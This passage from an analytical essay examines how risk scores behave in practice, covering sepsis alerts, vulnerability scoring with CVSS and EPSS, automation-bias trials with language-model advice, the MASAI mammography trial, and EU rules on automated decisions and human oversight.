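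Under the study's definition, patients can count as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can help create the record that makes it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. Against this, they found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones and that the old version had already been triggering alerts before the switch. The stable rate is reassuring, but the alerts could still have changed which patients were labelled as having sepsis.

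In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. In 2026, an Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that a critical meta-analysis of the company's tools had mostly covered first-generation models. The spokesperson also said that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

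### Prompt responses to TREWS alerts

A score can discriminate well without improving patients' outcomes. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) measured those outcomes for TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University that monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how they presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

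The 2026 commentary calls this a trial that showed reduced mortality, but the researchers did not assign prompt responses at random. Clinicians may have responded sooner to patients who were more likely to survive anyway. Suppose that 10% of patients with typical symptoms die and 20% of those with confusing symptoms die, however fast anyone responds. If 80% of the promptly confirmed patients have typical symptoms, their mortality is 12%. If only 50% of the other patients have typical symptoms, their mortality is 15%. Mortality is then three percentage points lower in the prompt group even though speed made no difference. Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the records include what made the symptoms confusing.

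Staffing could have a similar effect, because an overstretched team may respond late and also give worse care. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams said that the research team had controlled for as many factors as possible and that such environmental factors had little influence on how clinicians responded. This reasonably answers the staffing objection, but it doesn't address differences between patients that are missing from the records. The comparison also can't show what would have happened without TREWS, since every patient in it had an alert. Randomised trials of care guided by a score can show this.

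The TREWS results do not show a wrong target, poor transfer or pressure on the score. But if prompt treatment saved lives, it also changed the outcomes a hospital would use to check the system.

### How successful treatment changes the record

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a score that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

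Suppose a score flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and that without treatment 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The score is then right for 50% of the patients it flags and catches 50 of the 60 cases, or 83%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 cases, the records show 20 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the others. The same score now seems to be right for only 20% of the patients it flags and to catch only 67% of cases. Unlike in over-optimisation, the score's measured performance falls while patients benefit.

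Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using an existing hospital model. They kept its predictions unchanged but assumed that doctors treated some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes worked. The measured AUC dropped substantially as treatment became more common and more effective. In a further simulation, a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of patients treated made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it really was.

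They also derived a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the overall outcome rate caused by the score) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the score flagged 10% of patients and reduced the overall rate of deterioration from 6% to 3%. The true share is therefore 0.20 + 0.03/0.10, or 50%. To use the formula, a hospital must estimate how many cases the treatment prevented, and unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can bias that estimate, as they can in the TREWS study. The hospital could instead withhold the score from randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this raises ethical concerns once the score is part of normal care.

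The outcomes of unflagged patients are easier to interpret. If the score affects treatment only through its alerts, these patients receive the same care as they would have without it. In the example, 10 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate with or without the score, so a hospital can still use this group's outcomes to check for missed cases.

Recorded outcomes can also make a harmful score look good, as with the bank's default predictions. If doctors give up sooner on patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients die, and the score looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) identifies which models can do this kind of harm without losing accuracy. It also finds that a model may be helping patients if its discrimination, or ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, declines after deployment. A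 hospital that judged scores only by measured accuracy might therefore keep a harmful one and drop a useful one.

If a hospital retrains a score on records of successful treatment, the new version may rank similar patients too low, much as the retrained model in the factory example did with serviced machines. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. The researchers set a mortality model to flag 90% of the patients who died. After one round of retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed its advice and how well the treatment worked.

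One model can also distort the data for another. In the same study, a model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after introducing a model for kidney injury. No method of updating models worked in every setting, and the study concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions.

These simulations show pressure on a score, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions about doctors and treatments that hospitals can rarely check in advance. Developers of real scores already have to allow for this effect. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a score that estimates Scottish patients' risk of an emergency hospital admission. Family doctors could see the third version and may have acted on it, so the records may understate how many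 high-risk patients would have needed emergency care if their doctors had not intervened.

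## Observed performance of software vulnerability scores

Security teams have less data on outcomes than hospitals usually have, because most attacks on software flaws happen on computers the teams can't see. They also have more flaws than they can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median share of open flaws fixed each month was 15.5%. Teams often use a score to decide which flaws have to wait.

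### How CVSS turns eight answers into a number

The most common score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns it. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about the attack: whether it works over a network (AV), whether it needs special conditions (AC), whether the attacker needs an account (PR) and whether a user must first do something, such as open a file (UI). Three cover how badly the attack damages confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, called scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

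Each answer has a fixed weight. If the damage doesn't spread, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, combine the weights like this:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

Suppose that anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account, special conditions or help from a user, and that the attack does serious damage of all three kinds. C, I and A are then 0.56 each, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The other weights are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives an exploitability of 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. CVSS rates scores of 9.0 and above as critical. If a user first has to click on a link, the last weight drops to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, which CVSS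 rates as high.

These weights come from expert judgement rather than data on attacks. NIST (2022) explains that experts at FIRST maintain the formula this way because no ground truth was available. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft of the same report, found that scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from those of the nearest scoring system that fully matched the experts' recorded opinions. CVSS therefore resembles a reward model that has learned its raters' preferences well, but this agreement does not show whether the raters were right.

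FIRST (2023) states that the CVSS base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". It describes how bad an attack could be, but not how likely one is or whether the flawed software runs on a public website or an isolated test machine. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding that information. But when Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 59% used CVSS to decide what to fix first, and only 55% used the optional adjustments at work.

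Governments also based deadlines for fixing flaws on severity. A 2019 US directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix high ones, so whether an attack required a user to click a link could move a flaw from critical to high and double the time allowed.

### How far assessors disagree

The survey participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, and each rated four flaws from short written descriptions. They split roughly 60% to 40% on the Scope metric for every flaw for which Wunder and colleagues examined it. They also disagreed about whether stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs when somebody visits a web page, requires user interaction. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

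The table shows how those two questions affect the score of a typical flaw of this kind, which does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability.

| | Damage stays within the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| User has to act | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| User doesn't have to act | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The first three scores are medium and the last is high, although all four describe the same flaw.

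Assessors were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) had a different severity level from the original.

Ordinary flaws would probably cause less disagreement, because the researchers chose types of flaw and questions that experts had already called difficult. Half of the repeat ratings were for missing safeguards that some participants didn't consider flaws. But the study also included three of the most dangerous common types of flaw. Long experience with CVSS did not make participants more accurate, but consulting the official documentation while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read it.

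Assessors can score the same flaw differently without any of them being wrong. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit in a difficult way or an easier one. The organisation that registered it scored the scenario with the highest impact, while others might blend the two scenarios. Valid scores can also differ because assessors have different information about a flaw.

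### Do attackers choose the flaws with high scores?

Security researchers compare scores by efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of a team's fixes that address exploited flaws. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) gives the counts for a sample of 6,550 flaws, 276 of which attackers had exploited.

| Flaws the team fixes | Number | Exploited | Efficiency | Coverage |
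|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,550 | 276 | 4.2% | 100% |
| CVSS 8 and above | 1,652 | 135 | 8.2% | 48.9% |
| CVSS 9 and above | 813 | 69 | 8.5% | 25.0% |
| CVSS 10 | 432 | 41 | 9.5% | 14.9% |

Fixing only flaws that score 9 or above means fixing 744 that nobody exploits and leaving 207 exploited ones open. This is still twice as good as picking at random. Raising the cut-off from 8 to 10 hardly improves efficiency and loses more than two-thirds of the coverage. The highest scores are nearly useless for telling exploited flaws from the rest, but stricter selection doesn't reduce true quality here, whereas it does in over-optimisation.

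These figures are evidence only against using CVSS to predict attacks. They do not show whether CVSS measures severity correctly, because a flaw's severity is different from whether it is exploited. A team might reasonably start by fixing a flaw that is unlikely to be exploited but would be disastrous if it were.

### EPSS, a forecast learned from attacks

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. For its third version, Jacobs and colleagues collected 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022 from networks of security sensors. They trained the final model, a set of decision trees, on data from the year to the end of October 2022. The model uses 1,477 features of each flaw, including its age, the software vendor, keywords in its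 description and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. Scores change daily. Version 4 followed in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026.

Jacobs and colleagues tested version 3 on attacks from December 2022. The table also includes two simple lists: the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains, and the flaws covered by Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit.

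| What the team fixes | Share of all published flaws | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 and above | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same number of flaws | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| EPSS 0.36 and above | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Flaws in Metasploit | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

(The CVSS row doesn't quite fit the others. A third of the nearly 8,000 flaws attacked that month would give an efficiency of about 9%, so it may cover only flaws that had a version 3 score.)

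EPSS does far better than CVSS in this test, but the test is easy for EPSS in two ways. The final model had trained on earlier records of the same flaws, so it had to predict attacks in a new month but not on new flaws. The test records also came from the same kinds of sensor as its training data.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and left out flaws already in the KEV catalogue. CISA added 40 of the flaws to the catalogue in the following 180 days. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of them and the top 5% by CVSS included 5, while a random 5% would have included about 2. Twenty-one of the 40 were on neither list. Of 15,141 flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CISA added 11. The top 5% by CVSS included 4 of these and the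 top 5% by EPSS included 3, which is too few to show a difference between the scores.

CVSS scores alone determined few of the selections in this comparison. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places had to be filled from 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, the score worked out above. The researchers broke ties by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS result only to 9, so the lead of EPSS in 2025 doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. In 2026, a different rule could have reversed the order of the two systems.

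One flaw in the study had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days. Over the same period, its CVSS score in the reconstruction fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because a rating from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, took precedence over another organisation's. The lower score took the flaw off the CVSS list. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March 2026.

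*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that EPSS scores can be volatile, which is a problem for teams that plan their work weeks ahead. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or the model, and that EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. *FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for counting published exploit code as a warning sign without checking that the code works.

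The training labels have gaps too. Most of the sensors detect only attacks for which somebody has written a detection rule, and they monitor networks more closely than medical devices or factory equipment. If people write fewer rules for flaws they think unimportant, attacks on those flaws never enter the record, and EPSS has the selective-labels problem described earlier.

EPSS largely avoids the problem that successful treatment causes for sepsis scores. Its labels count any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attack fails or the target has already fixed the flaw, so a company that patches in response to a high score does not remove the attack from the data. Attackers may eventually abandon a flaw that nearly everyone has patched, but then the probability that EPSS estimates would really have fallen.

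### Lists and decision trees

The case for the KEV catalogue is that it lists only flaws CISA believes attackers have already used. It is short enough for a small team to work through, and about half of its flaws were under attack in the month that Jacobs and colleagues studied. The main criticisms are that its coverage is only 5.9% and that a flaw must do harm somewhere before it can be listed. Coverage is low partly because the sensors count every attempted attack, including failed ones. Even so, a flaw's absence from the catalogue doesn't show that it is safe to leave unpatched.

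Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) assigns each flaw an action instead of a numerical score. A team works through a decision tree by answering a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack and what harm it would do to the organisation's work. In CISA's version, the actions range from "track" to "act". Supporters like that SSVC makes the reasons for a decision visible and takes the organisation's circumstances into account. But people have to answer the questions, and SSVC does not rank flaws that are assigned the same action. FORGE cites a study in which CVSS, EPSS and SSVC disagreed significantly about the same flaws. Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Martinuz and Ceravolo tested SSVC, so there is no comparable figure for its coverage or efficiency.

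The US government has moved towards this approach. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued in June, sets deadlines for federal agencies from four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

If all four answers indicate the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in, as CyberScoop reported. None of the questions is about the CVSS score, so flaws rated 9.8 and 8.8 get the same deadline if their answers are the same. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. It is too early to know whether the new deadlines prevent more break-ins than the old ones.

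### More flaws than people can check

The number of published flaws has grown quickly. Each gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. *AI to ROI Metric* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of 45,207 in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) by late July, so either the pace rose steeply after that or the two totals cover different records.

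Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck said in an interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. If so, every cut-off becomes less efficient as more flaws are published. In the 2019 sample, doubling the number of unexploited flaws would lower the efficiency of fixing everything at CVSS 9 or above from 8.5% to 4.4%, with no change in the score or its coverage.

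The NVD used to add its own severity score to every flaw. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up even though they analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since April 2026, NIST has analysed only flaws that meet certain criteria. It also no longer routinely scores a flaw if the organisation that registered it, often the software's own maker, has already scored it.

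This leaves many flaws without an independent second score. Organisations other than the NVD had already supplied 76% of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used for the 2025 group and 65% for the 2026 group. When the researchers ignored those scores, CVSS caught 1 of the 40 flaws from 2025 instead of 5, so the outside scores were useful. A maker could still play down flaws in its own products, which is harder to notice without an independent score for comparison.

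AI systems are adding to the number of possible flaws that people must review. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 that the firms had not checked, and knew of 629 that had been fixed. It says human review limits the pace. It also prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the 94.2% may not hold for the roughly 31,600 that the firms had not reviewed.

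### Severity ratings by language models

If people can't review every finding, the model's rating may determine which ones they see. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers, using findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells its own data on which flaws matter, but the ledger is public, so others can check the count. Anthropic's earlier figures also show a gap. Of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, outside firms confirmed 62% at that level.

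Claude may overrate flaws, but selection would create some of this gap even if it didn't. Anthropic first reports the findings rated most severe. Random errors alone would make the findings that Claude rates highly seem milder to the maintainers on average, as in the noise model. A fair test would have Claude and the maintainers rate the same random sample of findings, including some that Claude rates low. The maintainers' ratings are also imperfect, since they may prefer not to call their own software critically flawed.

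A study cited by *FORGE* compared language models' answers to SSVC questions with experts' answers. The models consistently chose answers that were too severe and agreed poorly with the experts.

### Is anyone pushing the scores up?

None of this shows that using the scores has made them worse, but there is an incentive to inflate them. Bug-bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting flaws and usually pay more for severe ones, so a researcher gains by choosing the more severe answer when a CVSS question is open to interpretation. As the cross-site scripting example shows, two defensible answers can raise a flaw's rating from medium to high.

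Evidence that this happens on a large scale is thin. Buchanan cites figures from HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, showing that submissions rose by 76% and the average time to fix a flaw went from 160 to 230 days. These figures measure volume and delay, not how honestly people rate the reports. The clearest example of someone manipulating a score involves lowering it. A participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted to "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector" to force a low score, because the honest answers gave a number that seemed too high. This is a single case, and nobody was paying for the result.

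To check whether paying by severity inflates researchers' ratings, a bounty programme could compare them with its own staff's ratings, both before and after the payments began. Staff would have to rate the reports without seeing the researchers' scores. If the gap widened after the change, that would suggest the payments had inflated the researchers' ratings, whereas a constant gap might only mean that the two groups interpret the questions differently.

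Version 3 of EPSS counted mentions of a flaw on Twitter, and Jacobs and colleagues did not try to check what the posts said or filter out automated accounts. Someone could therefore try to raise a flaw's score by posting about it, though the effect might be small because the posts supplied only three of the model's 1,477 features.

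## Trials and field studies of people deciding with a score

Hospitals, public agencies and security teams usually leave the final decision to a person, who may notice that a score is wrong and ignore it. If reviewers did this reliably, a flawed score would waste some of their time but do little other harm. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and their reliability seems to depend largely on what else they know about the case.

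### A child-welfare score that went wrong

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. It reflected the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal part of the score was 18 or higher, the report was flagged, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

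A software fault made some scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared the original and recalculated scores with the workers' decisions. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores would have been unethical, so the fault provided rare evidence from real cases.

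The workers used the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share they investigated among reports that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%. They also often overrode the score, investigating 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of mistaken flags and less than 34% of correct ones, a modest difference.

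Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports and 15% of the others. The workers had therefore noticed real differences between the families, beyond a mismatch between two versions of a score.

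The recalculation may exaggerate the workers' skill somewhat. It used later records, which can change as a case develops, for example if staff identify a different perpetrator. If an investigation adds information that raises the recalculated score, the original score will seem too low in a case that workers chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

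This type of error was also easier to catch because workers could look up the correct values in the county's records. When a score has the wrong target, checking the records this way reveals no discrepancy. Doctors who chose patients for the extra-care programme described earlier had their own knowledge of those patients, yet they did little to correct a score that predicted cost instead of need.

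### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information indicates that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

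Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the drop in score on the flawed cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

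Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI system made by itself. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the system's answers with citations to medical literature. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the system's answer, and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

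In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found the system's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the citations came from the same system as the answer, so they were not an independent check on it.

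These 17 abandoned answers are 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of those in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct answer. Studies of automation bias can therefore report very different rates for similar behaviour, depending on which decisions they count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice moved 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%, from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side, while correct advice moved 29 the other way. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in the cases where it could have.

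Explaining an AI system's output doesn't necessarily protect people from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

Warnings about each case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trival in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

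However, testing with planted errors favours the traffic light, because the models behind it were not especially likely to make the same errors. Like the panels of AI judges described earlier, it could miss mistakes that language models have in common.

### Why reviewers catch some errors and miss others

The most plausible reason Allegheny County's workers did relatively well is that they had independent information. They had heard the call and could search the county's records, whereas the physicians in the citation study saw only evidence that the system had selected. However, none of these experiments varied only access to independent information, and the doctors in Pakistan could also consult other sources. A fluent recommendation may remove a reviewer's reason to look at other information.

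Experience in deciding without the score may also help. The county's workers had all learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias. That simulation included only 20 residents, who read descriptions of scans instead of the scans.

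The evidence on whether more time helps is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the records helped the call workers, and they cite earlier research in which time pressure increased overreliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. More time would be of little use to a reviewer who has only the score to consult.

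People may be slow to learn from outcomes when to distrust a score. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI system's classifications of patients and what happened when they gave or withheld a treatment. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the system. They did not know whether anyone had validated it, and may have assumed that it was reliable. Feedback at work is also often one-sided. A call worker may hear what an investigation found, but seldom learns what happened to a family that nobody visited.

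### MASAI, a randomised trial of score-guided screening

The experiments on wrong advice measure only one weakness. To find out whether people do better overall with a score, researchers have to compare them with people working without one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial made this comparison for breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan.

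Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, Transpara software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. They were supposed to look at these marks only after reading the scan without them. The same 16 radiologists read for both arms, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which arm to read for.

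*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

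| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that interval cancers became rarer. It did rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it was designed to do.

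This trial is the strongest available evidence that a score can safely guide how much attention people give each case. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, whereas the patients who got prompt responses to sepsis alerts differed from those who got late ones. The trial also measured outcomes separately from the score. Pathologists confirmed the cancers, and a cancer that the software underrated and the radiologist missed could still appear later as an interval cancer. The trial therefore obtained outcomes for low-scored cases, which most users of priority scores lack.

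Radiologists were told to recall women whose scans scored in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit the decisions not to recall with keeping false alarms low. They suggest that the radiologists may have learned to trust the software from the test results of women they recalled. Those results would not have promptly revealed cancers the radiologists had missed.

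Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65, but many of the extra cancers were probably ones that would have come to light after the follow-up ended or would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, which makes a large increase in harmless findings less likely. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

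The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The saving in readings clearly came from the score. The marks may account for most of the additional cancers detected, but testing this would have required a third group with scores but no marks.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely ignore low-scored cases. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 87 to 90% of the cancers found by screening had a score of 10. At that rate, 26 to 34 of the 262 cancers in the standard group would have had lower scores, and screening would have missed them if nobody had read those scans.

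The trial also did not put the score under the kind of pressure that causes over-optimisation. It used only one version of the software, and a woman can't alter her scan to get a higher score. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of scanner and mostly experienced readers. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a radiologist pointed out that scans in the United States typically have a single reader. The software therefore could not save a second reading for most scans there.

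### When producing a score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which arose after a lender refused a woman a loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency involved, had maintained that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

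The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it. Under the ruling, a score of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

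The evidence on overrides supports examining how people use a score, not just whether someone signs the decision. A reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little protection. But the share of recommendations that people follow is a poor measure of the score's influence, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. Allegheny County's workers investigated 66% of flagged reports, but before the score existed they investigated 58% of reports that would have deserved a flag. A bank might likewise have refused most low-scoring applicants without a score. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would show its influence more directly, but the CJEU did not require this or say how much reliance counts as strong.

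The ruling concerned credit and leaves open how the test applies to queues. If an agency reviews the 50 highest-scoring people out of 1,000 and never opens the other 950 files, the score alone determines who gets no review. There is a good argument that the agency draws strongly on the score, at least if a review would have made a significant difference to the people who were not reviewed. In MASAI, by contrast, a radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman, although the score automatically determined how many radiologists read her scan.

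The right to human intervention will help most if the reviewer learns something that was not used to produce the score. The person affected can provide such information by using their right to express a view. A reviewer who sees only the score and the agency's explanation of it is in much the same position as the physicians who read the system's own citations.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

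In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some uses such as policing and border control.

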